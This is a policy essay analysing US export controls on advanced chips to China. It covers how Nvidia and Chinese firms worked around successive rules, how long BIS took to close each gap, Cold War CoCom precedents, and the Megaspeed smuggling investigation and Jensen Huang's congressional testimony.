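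Three months later Huawei released a phone with a 7 nm processor from SMIC. SMEE's difficulties had not stopped SMIC, which used imported DUV machines, and the website was a poor guide to what SMIC's factories could do. Kendler's indicators might have shown whether China could build an advanced production line from scratch, but they could not show how much more SMIC could do with the machines it already owned.

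In January 2024 Kendler told a House subcommittee that BIS had room to improve but that there were "no big gaps", according to Export Compliance Daily's *BIS Has ‘No Big Gaps’ in Technology Controls, Official Says* (2024). She said BIS generally set its controls as technological floors, so they already covered later innovations. A floor still applies when a listed chip gets faster, but it doesn't cover a component that is missing from the list. High-bandwidth memory had no country-wide control of its own until December 2024.

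In April 2024, Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo said in CBS News' *Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo on U.S. microchip production* that Huawei's phone showed the controls were working, because its processor was years behind American ones. Fortune (2024) noted that the same processor was generations ahead of the point where Washington had hoped to halt China. Both statements can be true, because SMIC had gone well past the 14 nm limit that Kendler described and was still far behind TSMC. By then, the policy had failed if it aimed to hold China at a fixed level, but not if it aimed to preserve a lead.

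In December 2024, three weeks after her department had tightened the rules again, Raimondo told The Wall Street Journal that trying to hold China back was "a fool's errand" and ranked American chip subsidies above export controls (Ward and Fitch, 2024, *Raimondo: U.S. Needs to Invest to Win Chip Race*). She was defending the subsidy programme at the time, which may explain some of the contrast. She also likened the controls to "speed bumps", according to van Gerven (2025), in *US Commerce Secretary*. That implies a delay, but nobody can test the comparison without knowing how long a delay she meant.

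### What secret assessments could change

Officials had more information than they published. Kendler said BIS used classified reporting to judge how well its controls worked. Estevez described a secure room full of analysts, who could ask the intelligence agencies to look into particular questions.

A classified forecast from 2022 could considerably change how we judge officials' foresight. If analysts had predicted that SMIC would reach 7 nm within a year or so, at low volume and high cost, then officials had accepted something like the Huawei phone in advance, and its release is not evidence of poor foresight. If analysts had instead predicted that SMIC would stay at 14 nm, the controls were based on a mistake. Goujon and colleagues describe a panic in Washington that made the Biden administration more eager to tighten the rules, which suggests surprise but does not show what analysts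 had told their superiors.

Officials may have had a forecast that they chose not to publish. Publishing it would have revealed to Beijing where Washington thought China was weakest, and given critics a date on which to declare the controls a failure.

### The assumptions behind the diffusion rule

By early 2025, according to Goujon and colleagues at Rhodium Group, US officials took it for granted that China would become more self-reliant, one of the critics' main points, and accepted this as a drawback of the controls. They now wanted China to build its chip industry without foreign help and to have little left over to sell abroad.

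The AI diffusion rule of January 2025 was part of this strategy. It gave 18 countries largely free access to advanced AI chips, kept the effective ban on China, and set quotas for most other countries, which formed a middle tier. Each middle-tier country could import the equivalent of about 50,000 Nvidia H100 chips between 2025 and 2027, or up to twice as many if it aligned its export controls with those of the United States. Approved American cloud companies could build data centers outside these quotas, but they had to keep at least half of their advanced chips in the United States and could place no more than 7 percent in any one middle-tier country.

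Six weeks after BIS published the rule, Goujon and colleagues set out five assumptions behind it and the wider policy:

1. Controls will hold back Chinese chip production and widen the American lead in AI hardware.
2. Chinese AI companies will mostly stay confined to their home market.
3. Other countries will come to depend on American chips and cloud services, so Washington can set the terms of access.
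4. American developers can protect their investment in leading models from rivals who would build on it for free.
5. Electricity demand will grow exponentially with demand for AI.

A gap in the controls on servicing weakened the assumption about Chinese chip production. In October 2022 the American toolmakers had to withdraw their engineers from China's advanced production lines at once, while their foreign competitors only had to withdraw staff with US passports. Japan and the Netherlands later restricted spare parts and upgrades, but when Goujon and colleagues wrote, neither government had agreed to restrict the servicing of machines already in Chinese factories. The companies argued that if servicing were restricted, Chinese engineers trained on the machines would take over, which would speed up localisation and leave foreign suppliers unable to see what was happening in Chinese factories.

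Goujon and colleagues replied that any delay the controls had caused was shrinking as SMIC improved its process with foreign help. They cited a Financial Times report that the share of usable chips on SMIC's line for Huawei's AI processors had risen from 20 to 40 percent in a year. An article in Time had compared advanced Chinese factories without American technology to airlines cut off from Boeing and Airbus. Such an airline can keep flying its old aircraft for years if somebody still services them.

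Officials assumed that China could not compete abroad because domestic orders would overwhelm SMIC's limited capacity, leaving Huawei too few AI chips to equip data centres in other countries. They may have been right about hardware. But a week after BIS published the rule, the Chinese developer DeepSeek released R1, a model that anyone could download. American cloud companies soon offered it on their own machines, so it spread abroad without Chinese chips. DeepSeek's success also weakened the idea that American developers could protect their lead in models. OpenAI had unveiled o1, a comparable model, only four months earlier, and DeepSeek charged about 4 percent as much for access to R1 as OpenAI did for o1.

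According to Goujon and colleagues, BIS officials believed that Chinese AI developers would inevitably fall behind as the gap in computing power grew. The first big test would be Nvidia's Blackwell generation, which reached American data centres in late 2024 and was due to dominate outside China by 2026. This second-hand account is the closest thing in the public record to an official forecast with a date, and it can be checked against estimates of computing power. Goujon and colleagues themselves rejected the idea that R1 had made large computing power unnecessary, because American developers could adopt the same efficient techniques and run them on more chips.

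The quotas never faced a test of their own, because BIS dropped the rule before most companies had to comply.

### What happened to the Cold War embargo

From 1949 to 1994, the United States, most of its NATO allies and Japan restricted sales of sensitive technology to the Soviet bloc through the Coordinating Committee for Multilateral Export Controls (CoCom). This informal body met in Paris and agreed on lists of goods its members would not sell. In *Hard Then, Harder Now*, published in the Texas National Security Review in 2025, the political scientists Jennifer Lind and Michael Mastanduno compare CoCom with the controls on China and judge both inadequate.

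CoCom's lists tended to grow, partly because American officials changed their minds about what to control. In 1976 a Pentagon task force under Fred Bucy of Texas Instruments concluded that the knowledge needed to design and manufacture a product mattered more than the product itself. An official can ask who will use a particular computer, but anyone can use the knowledge of how to make computers. The Pentagon's list of critical technologies came to cover fifteen broad fields. The October 2022 rules similarly went beyond AI chips to cover the machines and expertise for making them.

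The lists also grew for political reasons. Presidents Carter and Reagan used export controls to punish Soviet conduct, including the invasion of Afghanistan. Members of Congress publicised cases in which Western goods had helped the Soviet military, so officials found it safer to restrict too much than too little. In the 1980s the Pentagon still insisted on controlling personal computers that were on sale almost everywhere.

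But CoCom also let many restricted goods through. Members could ask for exceptions, and in the 1970s these numbered in the thousands each year. Under one exception, the American company Bryant Grinder sold the Soviet Union precision machines for making ball bearings, which probably improved the guidance of Soviet missiles.

In the most notorious violation, the Japanese company Toshiba Machine and Kongsberg, a Norwegian state-owned arms maker, sold the Soviet Union computer-controlled milling machines, which a Leningrad shipyard used to make quieter submarine propellers. American analysts discovered the propellers in 1987. Toshiba had at first turned the Soviet buyers down, but it reconsidered when it learned that French companies were already selling them similar equipment. France justified its sales partly by arguing that CoCom did not work very well. Once one supplier agreed to sell, the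 others had less reason to refuse.

Nobody knows how long CoCom's controls delayed the Soviet Union. Maurice Mountain, who directed the Pentagon's work on export controls, estimated in 1978 that the controls had contributed to an American lead of about two to five years in electronics. The Pentagon later calculated, using documents from a Soviet defector, that Soviet acquisition of Western technology had cut the lead in microelectronics from 10–12 years in the mid-1970s to 4–6 years in the mid-1980s. These figures are hard to reconcile. If the lead shrank steadily, the later calculation implies that it was still about nine years in 1978, nearly twice Mountain's upper figure. Neither estimate separates the effect of the controls from everything else that kept the Soviet Union behind.

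Lind and Mastanduno think the Soviet economic system held back Soviet technology more than CoCom did. The Soviet Union obtained plenty of Western technology. A senior CIA official said in 1982 that intelligence operations had supplied about three-quarters of the militarily significant Western items in Soviet hands. But the country struggled to use them. Factory managers had to meet production quotas, and a new process could disrupt output for months. Industries had few direct links with one another, so a factory that wanted to adopt a new machine could not easily find the suppliers it needed. Managers at one chemical plant made the British exporters of its equipment rewrite the manual to specify how many turns, and in which direction, would open a valve. Copying was also so slow that by the time Soviet engineers had reproduced a Western plant, the West had newer technology.

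If this is right, the West's long lead is weak evidence that export controls work. But the two explanations overlap. A factory with a stolen machine gets no training, spare parts or advice from the maker, so the embargo may have caused some of the Soviet Union's trouble absorbing technology. The economist Philip Hanson, whose research supplies much of the evidence about Soviet factories, still concluded that CoCom was "probably" an important constraint on Soviet military development.

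### How far the comparison holds

Chipmaking is much more concentrated than the trade in milling machines was. Several countries could supply what the Leningrad shipyard needed, which is why one violation led to another. Only ASML makes EUV machines, so no competitor can undercut the Dutch refusal to sell, and that part of the embargo has held since 2019. Etching and deposition machines are closer to the Cold War case because companies in several countries make them. CoCom's history therefore suggests that the EUV ban would last and the other equipment controls would leak.

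In most other respects, Washington has a harder task now. The Soviet bloc accounted for at most 10 percent of CoCom members' total trade, whereas China is the largest trading partner of Germany, Japan, South Korea and Taiwan. Beijing can retaliate against all of them, for instance by withholding gallium, germanium and other minerals. CoCom's members also shared an enemy and made decisions together, while Washington now negotiates with one government at a time.

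The United States can make up for some of this with the foreign direct product rule. It tried something similar during the Cold War. After the Polish government imposed martial law in December 1981, Reagan restricted American exports to the Soviet Union, and in June 1982 he extended the sanctions to European companies helping to build a Soviet gas pipeline. European governments told the companies to carry on. Washington's position is stronger today because nearly every advanced chip factory uses American machines. A former Biden administration official told Lind and Mastanduno that the Netherlands had agreed to its controls only "under significant duress".

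Threats of this kind encourage foreign companies to avoid American parts altogether. According to Lind and Mastanduno, US restrictions on satellite exports cut American companies' share of the world market from 63 percent in 1998 to 41 percent in 2005. Few other precedents show how fast companies can design out American parts, but satellite makers did not depend on a supplier as hard to replace as ASML.

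Lind and Mastanduno see the biggest difference in China's ability to absorb technology. Chinese companies account for about 80 percent of the world's solar cell exports and supply a similar share of its lithium-ion batteries. But China built its solar industry with Australian expertise and Californian venture capital, which shows how well Chinese companies use foreign technology when they can get it. The evidence that they can reinvent technology foreigners refuse to sell is thinner than Lind and Mastanduno suggest. They credit SMIC with 5 nm chips, for example, but a teardown of Huawei's Mate 70 Pro phone, which Goujon and colleagues cite, found only marginal improvements in its processor. China could still fall into the Soviet trap in lithography if ASML improves its machines faster than Chinese engineers can copy them.

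### What officials could have known in 2022

Officials could have predicted much of China's response from public sources. In 2014 the Chinese government set a goal of leading the world in every part of the chip supply chain by 2030, according to the Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Export Controls and China*. Any engineer who followed the industry knew that TSMC had made 7 nm chips without EUV. CoCom had shown that suppliers in countries outside an embargo pick up business from suppliers in countries that join it.

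Officials had also heard the argument that a ban would give Chinese chip designers the customers they lacked. Critics had been making it since 1 September 2022, weeks before the October rules, when news broke that Washington was blocking sales of Nvidia's and AMD's best chips, as CSIS noted at the time. The controls on foundries, machines and components were a sensible answer to it. A control can be worth imposing even when officials foresee the response, if the delay it causes outweighs the drawbacks, and supporters thought it did. In December 2022 Rasser and Wolf argued in *The Right Time For Chip Export Controls* that, despite some flaws, the administration had got the scope, scale and timing right.

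Public sources were much less informative about how quickly export controls lose their force. American companies lost a third of their share of the satellite market in seven years, and the Pentagon estimated that the Soviet Union halved the American lead in microelectronics in about ten. Both cases differ too much from chipmaking to give a reliable figure for China, but they would have justified a working assumption that the controls would lose much of their force within a decade. Officials could then have decided in advance which signs would show that the controls were weakening faster than that.

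Estevez preferred to keep the controls under constant review. He said at CNAS that BIS would keep up with changes in the technology, and that his review of China policy would end when China changed its behaviour. An agency that continually revises its rules relies less on accurate forecasts, if it notices and closes each workaround before Chinese companies get most of what they wanted.

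## How each rule was worked around and how long the fix took

The constant review that Estevez preferred works only if BIS closes gaps quickly. BIS first updated the rules after twelve months and dealt with the best-known gap, which had let Nvidia sell slightly altered chips to China. Gaps left open by that update usually stayed open until the next one, more than a year later. The table shows the number of months between the publication of each rule and its fix.

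| Rule | Response | Fix | Months |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2022: AI chips restricted only above both a speed limit and a link limit | Nvidia slows the link and sells the A800 and H800 | October 2023: BIS drops the link test | 12 |
| October 2022: chip ban covers China and Macau | Chinese companies buy through subsidiaries abroad | October 2023: BIS extends the ban to those subsidiaries | 12 |
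| October 2022: working memory restricted at 18 nm or below | CXMT relabels its 17 nm process as 18.5 nm | December 2024: BIS adds physical criteria | 26 |
| October 2022: equipment barred from factories that make advanced chips | Factories next door, declared as less advanced, keep buying | December 2024: partial fix | 26 |
| October 2022: no country-wide limit on high-bandwidth memory | Chinese chip designers buy it abroad | December 2024: BIS restricts it | 26 |
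| October 2022: sales of chips restricted, but not rental | Chinese companies rent computing power abroad | November 2026: BIS restricts remote access | 49 |
| October 2023: limits on speed and density | Nvidia designs the H20, L20 and L2 | April 2025: licence requirement for the H20, relaxed in July | 18 |
| January 2025: foundries can clear chips through approved packagers | Chinese companies could order through shell companies in third countries | November 2026: BIS narrows this route | 22 |

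Half of these gaps stayed open for more than two years. Most of the responses were plainly legal. Using the neighbouring factories and the shell companies was less clearly so, because a supplier breaks the law if it knows where the goods are really going.

### The A800 and H800

The Bureau of Industry and Security set its October 2022 limits close to the specifications of Nvidia's A100. Its example of a chip at the speed limit of 4,800 was one that performs 300 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers. The A100 performs 312 trillion, and it exchanges data with other chips at 600 gigabytes per second, which was exactly the other limit.

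But a chip needed a licence only if it reached both the speed limit and the link limit. Nvidia left the A100's score at 4,992, cut its link to 400 gigabytes per second and sold the result as the A800. It made the same change to the A100's successor, the H100, cutting its link from 900 gigabytes per second to 400. The resulting H800 scored about 15,800, more than three times the speed limit, but was legal because of its slower link. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia Readies New AI and HPC GPUs for China Market* describes the slower connections as Nvidia's way of complying with the rules.

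BIS limited the link because developers train a large model on thousands of chips that must keep exchanging results, and a slow link leaves the chips waiting. The loss is small, however, if the chips spend most of their time calculating. If a job on A100s takes 80 seconds of calculation and 20 seconds of data exchange, the exchange takes 30 seconds on A800s, and the whole job takes 110 seconds instead of 100. A cut as large as the H800's would lengthen the same job to 125 seconds. Engineers can reduce the loss further by having the chips calculate and exchange data at the same time.

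In its October 2023 rule, the Bureau of Industry and Security found that such chips were "nearly comparable" for training, citing public reporting, comments on the earlier rules and the intelligence agencies. It also described the 2022 approach as "calibrated" in that rule.

The fix could not recover the chips Nvidia had already sold. Allen and Goldston point out that DeepSeek trained its R1 model on H800s, which were unrestricted until October 2023.

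### The H20

BIS could have dropped the link test and just lowered the speed limit from a score of 4,800 to 1,600. According to CSET, a technology policy centre at Georgetown University, that would also have caught gaming chips and discontinued data-centre chips, which officials did not want to control. They added performance density to tell efficient new chips from inefficient old ones. Data-centre chips in the strictest category needed a full licence. For those outside it, exporters had to notify BIS 25 days before export to China if the chip had a score from 2,400 up to 4,800 and a density from 1.6 up to 5.92, or a score of at least 1,600 and a density from 3.2 up to 5.92. All other data-centre chips needed no licence under these limits.

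Nvidia designed three chips for the last category. Tom's Hardware's *No, Nvidia Isn't Breaking GPU Sanctions Against China, Says Analyst* lists their scores and densities, and each chip is just below a different threshold. The H20 scored 2,368, 1.3 percent below the 2,400 threshold. The L20 scored 1,912, but its density was 3.13, below the threshold of 3.2. The L2 had a density of 5.2 but stayed legal because it scored 1,544, below the 1,600 threshold.

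The H20 also needed a density below 3.2. Nvidia achieved this by using the same large piece of silicon as the H100 with most of its calculating capacity disabled. BIS divides the score by the whole area of the logic chip, including any part that does no calculating, so disabling capacity lowered the density as well as the score. The H20's score of 2,368 divided by its area of 814 square millimetres gives a density of 2.9. BIS had treated low density as a sign of an old chip, but a modern chip with most of its capacity disabled also has low density.

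Nvidia also adapted quickly. *Nvidia's New China AI Chips Circumvent US Restrictions* (Patel, Nishball and Xie, 2023) reported on 9 November that samples of the new chips already existed and that mass production would start within a month. BIS had published the new limits only 23 days earlier, and they would not formally take effect for another eight days.

The October 2023 limits still made a big difference for training, because a Chinese developer would need almost seven H20s to match the score of one H100. But Patel and colleagues put the H20 more than 20 percent ahead of the H100 at running finished large language models. To generate each new piece of text, a chip has to read the model's parameters from memory, so memory speed often determines how fast it can generate text. The H20 reads 4,000 gigabytes per second and the H100 reads 3,350. If the parameters take up 70 gigabytes, the H20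 can read them 57 times a second and the H100 can read them 48 times.

The limits did not measure memory speed. This mattered more once developers began building reasoning models, which generate a lot of text before they answer. In April 2025 the US finally required a licence for the H20 and, as Nvidia told investors, for any other chip that matched its memory or link speed.

### Relabelled memory and neighbouring factories

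CXMT relabelled its manufacturing process, according to Dylan Patel's account to Welch and Schneider, and did not even have to change the product. The October 2022 rule on AI chips also relied on the manufacturer's own claims, since BIS took a chip's speed from the highest figure in the maker's manual or brochure. But customers would notice if a chip ran at a different speed from the one advertised, whereas the name of the manufacturing process doesn't matter to memory buyers.

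The physical criteria of December 2024 closed this gap on paper, and BIS revised its definition of advanced chips again the following month. CXMT stayed off the Entity List. It was Applied Materials' largest Chinese customer, according to Patel, so listing it would have been expensive for the American company.

Neighbouring factories posed a harder problem. The October 2022 rule barred equipment from any "facility" in China that made advanced chips, but a company can own several buildings on one site. Enclosed bridges carry wafers between some of SMIC's buildings. An American company could therefore sell SMIC an etching machine for a building that officially made only 28 nm chips, and SMIC could send 7 nm wafers across the bridge to be etched. Patel said the factories SMIC had opened since 2022 faced no restrictions beyond the end-use rule, because SMIC declared they would make chips only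 at 28 nm and above.

In December 2024 BIS added language about physical connections between factories. Gregory Allen thought it would apply only where equipment could definitely serve both buildings, and Patel did not think it solved the problem. BIS also put many more factories on the Entity List by name. Allen read this as an admission, since selling them equipment for advanced chips was already illegal. With a named list, exporters and Dutch or Japanese officials do not have to work out what a factory really makes.

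The December rules also left new openings. They created a licence exception for limited exports to less advanced factories, which Squire Patton Boggs' *The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) Issues Concurrent Rules* describes as a way to let American companies keep serving the market for older technology. On the day the rules came out, Patel noticed that they seemed to cover complete machines but not their subsystems, which American suppliers could still sell to Chinese toolmakers not on the Entity List.

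### The foundry rule

A Chinese company can also get advanced chips by designing them and paying a foreign foundry to make them. The foundry has to work out whether the finished product will exceed the American limits. CSET explains that foundries cannot calculate a chip's score or density from the design files, so they depend mainly on what the customer tells them. In October 2023 BIS required foundries to investigate further if a design would go into a product with more than 50 billion transistors and high-bandwidth memory.

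This did not stop TSMC from making parts for Huawei's Ascend chips in 2024. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) concluded that "more safeguards are needed", according to Wilson Sonsini's *New BIS Rule Expands Export Controls and Due Diligence Requirements* (2025). In January 2025 it issued the foundry rule, *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025). BIS now presumes that any logic chip from an advanced production line is a restricted data-centre chip unless the foundry or packaging company shows that it isn't.

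WilmerHale's *BIS Issues Export Control Compliance Requirements for Semiconductor Fabricators* (2025) lists three ways to do so. The designer could be a company that BIS had approved or authorised. If not, the foundry or an approved packaging company could confirm that the finished chip had fewer than 30 billion transistors. That limit is well below the A100's 54 billion but high enough for most phone and laptop processors. Checking at the packaging stage makes sense because the packager handles the complete product, including any memory, while the foundry may see only one piece of it.

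The system depends on BIS processing applications promptly. From 13 April 2026, a designer that has applied for approval counts as authorised for only 180 days, according to ArentFox Schiff's *BIS Implements Additional Due Diligence Measures*. If BIS takes longer to decide, even an honest designer loses that status, and its foundry has to treat its chips as suspect.

A Chinese company could get around the rule by setting up a design firm in a third country and sending its chips through an approved packager. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) therefore leaves fewer ways to overcome the presumption if the designer is in a country that needs a licence for advanced chips. The location of the designer's ultimate parent company can also count, according to Morrison Foerster. In *美, 동남아 우회 AI칩 '패스트트랙' 닫았다…韓 파운드리·후공정 악영향 우려*, the Korean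 journalist 이 (2026) describes the target as Chinese shell companies abroad and reports worries that Samsung's foundry and Korean packaging companies will also suffer.

### Why revision took so long

The slow pace was partly intentional. According to CSET, the Biden administration expected in 2023 to update the controls once a year. An annual schedule is reasonable for technical progress, which comes in product generations, but not for a competitor that can have samples of a new chip ready in three weeks.

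Commerce, State, Defense, Energy and, where appropriate, the Treasury also have to decide together whom to put on the Entity List. They can add a company by majority vote but need a unanimous vote to remove one. The larger rules also involve the White House and the intelligence agencies. By November 2026 BIS no longer led the process, even formally. The Bureau of Industry and Security's press release for the remote access rule, *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), states that the rule was "written by and at the direction of" the Treasury and the National Security Council.

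Industry slows the process because BIS needs companies' technical knowledge and because companies use this access to protect their sales. Before October 2023, BIS worked through 43 submissions on 78 topics and consulted its advisory committees at length about the chip limits. Patel blames company lobbyists for the loopholes in the equipment rules. When companies asked for more time to prepare for new rules, BIS replied that a six-month delay in 2022 would have let Chinese buyers stockpile. It still allowed 30 days for most of the October 2023 changes, and until 31 December for some of those announced on 2 December 2024, as Kelley Drye's *Commerce Department Strengthens Export Controls Through New Interim Rules* records.

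Washington also had to persuade allied governments. Gina Raimondo said in December 2024 that she had to make sure China could not "just buy this stuff from Japan or Korea or the Europeans", as Allen and Goldston report. The need to persuade them explains the slow equipment rules well, but it does not explain the delays over the A800 and the H20. American companies designed those chips, and Washington needed no ally's permission to stop their sale. But BIS published its chip and equipment rules together in October 2023, so the chip fix may have had to wait for the equipment talks.

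Defenders of the gradual approach can point out that narrow rules helped keep allies cooperating. The Dutch and Japanese governments adopted their own equipment controls, and a broader American ban would have required them to give up much more trade. BIS also did not weaken the chip limits in its revisions under Biden. The score of the best Nvidia chip that a Chinese company could freely buy fell 85 percent, from about 15,800 before October 2023 to 2,368 afterwards. That was a substantial tightening for training, although the lower-scoring chip, the H20, was excellent at running models. The gradual approach is hardest to defend on timing, because Chinese companies could keep whatever they had bought before each revision.

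### The reversals of 2025 and 2026

BIS took 18 months to restrict the H20, and the administration dropped the restriction after three months. Allowing sales of the H200 then returned the legal limit to its 2023 level. The H200 has the same performance score as the H800, about 15,800, but it has faster memory and the full link speed of 900 gigabytes per second. Since January 2026, Chinese companies have been able to seek licensed supplies of a better chip than the one BIS banned in October 2023.

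The comparison is a little unfair to the new policy. The H800 belonged to Nvidia's newest generation in 2023, whereas by 2026 American companies were buying the much faster Blackwell chips. Exporters of the H200 also need a licence and must meet volume limits and testing requirements. The policy resembles the fixed lag of the early 2000s.

BIS also suspended a fix for the Entity List. In September 2025 it extended the restrictions on listed companies to their majority-owned affiliates, to stop them from ordering through unlisted subsidiaries. The administration suspended the rule that November, after about six weeks in force, as part of a trade truce with Beijing. According to BIS's *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls* (2026), the suspension now runs until 10 January 2027.

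Elly Rostoum of CEPA, a transatlantic policy think tank, attributes the confusion to a disagreement about what is possible. In Rostoum's account, the White House assumes it can shape China's technological rise but not stop it, while Congress still believes in denying China the technology. A company planning its sales to China has to guess which view will prevail. Rostoum also notes that the administration put a 25 percent tariff on some advanced chips in the same period.

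### Whether older chips keep China dependent

Supporters argue that the sales keep Chinese developers dependent on American technology. When Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick defended the return of the H20 in July 2025, he told CNBC that he wanted to sell China enough for its developers to become addicted to American technology, while holding back the best chips.

The argument is that moving code from Nvidia's CUDA software to Huawei's chips takes so much work that few developers will do it if they can buy Nvidia chips that are good enough. Huawei then earns less, and fewer outside programmers find the faults in its software, so its products improve more slowly. Washington could still cut off supplies later, when China would have weaker alternatives.

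But a chip weak enough to be safe may be too weak to keep its buyers. In November 2023 Patel and colleagues ranked Huawei's Ascend 910B between the A100 and the H100 in performance and reported that several large Chinese cloud companies were buying it. The H20 had less than half the A100's score, so it competed mainly on memory speed and software. The H200 is much more attractive to buyers, but each one adds nearly seven times as much computing power as an H20.

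Buyers also need to expect the supply to last before they will rely on it, and the 2025 halt made that harder to believe. Beijing has since discouraged purchases of Nvidia chips. The leverage is also hard to use, because threatening to cut off supplies encourages customers to prepare for a cutoff.

The case for selling older Nvidia chips to China also depends on whether Huawei can meet demand for its own. If Huawei can sell every chip its suppliers can make, Nvidia's sales take no orders away from it and only add to China's computing power. Huawei would lose business only once it could make more chips than Chinese companies wanted to buy, so on this reasoning, that is when selling older chips makes most sense.

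## Smuggling and rented computing power in enforcement records

Chinese companies could legally buy Nvidia's redesigned chips, which were weaker than the banned ones. Those that wanted the banned chips could buy smuggled ones or rent time on chips in another country. Smuggling was always illegal, but renting was generally legal until November 2026. Enforcement records therefore cover some of the smuggling and almost none of the renting.

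### Why both were foreseeable

AI chips suit smugglers because they are small and expensive. A server full of them is smaller than a refrigerator and costs about $400,000 at the prices in recent customs data. The legal supply chain is also long. Nvidia sells to server makers, which supply distributors and data-centre operators, and these may resell the servers or rent them out. Each company knows its own customers but often doesn't know who those customers sell or rent to.

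The export rules relied heavily on what the exporter knew. Until November 2026, an exporter could in practice send advanced chips to a Singaporean company without a licence if the company had no Chinese parent and the exporter did not know the chips were going on to China. An intermediary could therefore defeat the control by lying about the final user.

BIS placed renting outside the rules in 2009 and repeated that position in 2014, according to Wiley Rein's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), so renting was foreseeable. When a Chinese developer trains a model in a Malaysian data centre, the chips stay in Malaysia and only data crosses the border. The October 2022 rules kept this position but made the same chips unavailable in China, which gave Chinese developers a strong reason to rent abroad.

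Chinese firms adapted quickly. CSIS's *Insight into the U.S. Semiconductor Export Controls Update*, which discusses the October 2023 revision, mentions that the AI company iFlytek had rented access to Nvidia's A100 chips through third parties. It also cites accusations that SenseTime, another AI company, had used intermediaries to buy banned components. Both routes were therefore public knowledge about three years before BIS restricted renting.

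Washington had tried earlier to close the gap. The abandoned AI diffusion rule included limited restrictions on cloud access. The House passed a Remote Access Security Act in 2024, but it stalled in the Senate, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2026), a Washington think tank. The House passed a revised version on 12 January 2026, which would give BIS explicit power over remote access, according to Latham & Watkins' *What the Remote Access Security Act Means for Export Controls Compliance Programs*. Industry groups and foreign governments object to giving the agency such broad power over an international service. Doubts about BIS's legal powers may partly explain the delay, but the agency eventually acted without the new law.

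### The Megaspeed investigation

Megaspeed International is a Singaporean data-centre company that bought chips from Nvidia. US officials suspect it of passing some of them to China. Megaspeed denies wrongdoing and says it complies with American and local law, according to ChinaTechNews.com's *US blacklists Megaspeed, targeting firm central to Nvidia crisis* (2026).

Commerce Department investigators began examining Megaspeed in 2024. In May 2025 they asked Nvidia for records of its direct and indirect sales to Megaspeed, and in June American and Singaporean officials carried out an on-site check, according to a summary by the news aggregator AiSeek, *US blacklists Megaspeed and six other Southeast Asian companies* (2026).

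The inquiry later stopped, and there are two accounts of why. *Commerce halted its Megaspeed probe after Nvidia’s lawyer stepped in* (Stanciuc, 2026) relays a New York Times report, attributed to unnamed officials, that Nvidia's general counsel had contacted the investigators in August 2025, citing permission from Jeffrey Kessler, the under secretary in charge of BIS. *U.S. Commerce Pauses Megaspeed Inquiry After Justice Department Request* (EconoTimes, 2026) attributes the pause to the Justice Department.

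Both accounts can be true. Agencies often stand aside when prosecutors take over a case, and the earlier contact from Nvidia's lawyer does not prove that Nvidia caused the pause. The Commerce Department says it acted "strictly by the book". According to Public Trust Tracker's *Commerce Department's Megaspeed export-control inquiry and its transfer to the Justice Department* (2026), the Justice Department has not confirmed that it is investigating, and no charges or court filings were public by 1 December 2026, so outsiders cannot tell whether the case moved forward or was dropped.

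The Commerce Department put Megaspeed on the Entity List on 23 November 2026, as Revell (2026) reported in *Trump admin adds Megaspeed to Commerce Department trade blacklist after Nvidia scandal*. It also listed six other companies in Singapore, Malaysia and Thailand, some of them Megaspeed affiliates. BIS will normally refuse licences for sales to any of the seven. It cited a "significant risk" of the companies "being or becoming involved" in diversion, but did not state that any diversion had occurred, as Bot Mutiny's *Commerce Adds Megaspeed and Six Other Companies to Entity List* (2026) points out.

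The listing also came late, about two years after the investigation began and after Nvidia had stopped selling to Megaspeed. A listing can block further purchases but cannot retrieve chips already delivered. In the same week, Nvidia Blackwell chips turned up at a Shanghai data centre linked to a former Megaspeed executive. This was more direct evidence of diversion, though it does not show who shipped the chips.

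### What Nvidia told Congress

Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said in a written statement on 1 December that Nvidia had not sold restricted chips to any customer it believed was diverting them to China. He added that Megaspeed had not diverted any "to the best of my knowledge" (Stanciuc, 2026, *Jensen Huang tells Congress ‘national security must set the boundaries’*).

Two House committees interviewed Jensen Huang in private the same day. He could not tell them how many AI chips Nvidia had sold to Megaspeed, what checks it had made on the company or why it had stopped supplying it, according to the House Foreign Affairs Committee's *Top Five Takeaways From Jensen Huang's Transcribed Interview* (2026). PBS News' *Nvidia CEO Huang said he did not know or could not recall* (2026) reports that the committees counted 138 uses of "I do not recall" and 122 of "I don't know" in a transcript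 of more than 250 pages. The Republican majority wrote the list of takeaways and was plainly hostile to Huang, so it may have left out answers that helped him. His poor recall is also weak evidence of what Nvidia as a company knew, because he said its general counsel, Tim Teter, was responsible for export compliance and customer checks.

Huang did change his position on smuggling in general. In 2025 he said there was "no evidence of any AI chip diversion". He later told the committees that he had seen reports of smuggling and did not deny it, but would not say whether he stood by the earlier remark.

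Huang testified in public to the Senate Banking Committee two days later. The committee's Republican chairman, Tim Scott, opened the hearing by citing reports that Chinese developers were remotely using advanced American chips in Singapore, Malaysia and Thailand (Hendrix, 2026, *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee*). Elizabeth Warren, the senior Democrat, asked why the government had let Nvidia's sales continue.

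### Whether BIS could enforce its own rules

CBS News' *Lutnick, deputies impeded probes into Nvidia chip smuggling, insiders say* cites sources who claim that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick and his deputies obstructed investigations. One source said that cases "died inside Commerce", and investigators took them to the FBI instead. The Megaspeed case might suggest that BIS had too few investigators, but if the sources are right, a larger budget would not have led Commerce to pursue these cases, because investigators had already found them and their superiors did not want to pursue them. Like the New York Times report, however, the account depends on insiders, who may have their own grievances.

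BIS also lost some control over policy. *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (Stan, 2026) quotes a fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations who had never before seen a BIS rule written by another part of government. BIS still has to enforce the November rule, which adds a great deal of work. Its staff must now review licences for five more countries, read monthly reports on exempt sales and work out who is renting chips in data centres around the world.

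### How many chips got through

Enforcement records include only the smuggling that investigators detect. If they find 20 shipments in one year and 40 in the next, smuggling may have doubled, or it may have stayed the same while detection improved from one shipment in ten to one in five. The dates of public actions can also mislead. In the Megaspeed case, the Entity List additions and the congressional testimony all date from late 2026, but the investigation goes back to 2024. A count of public enforcement actions would show a surge when Washington began to focus on smuggling, even if smuggling had not increased.

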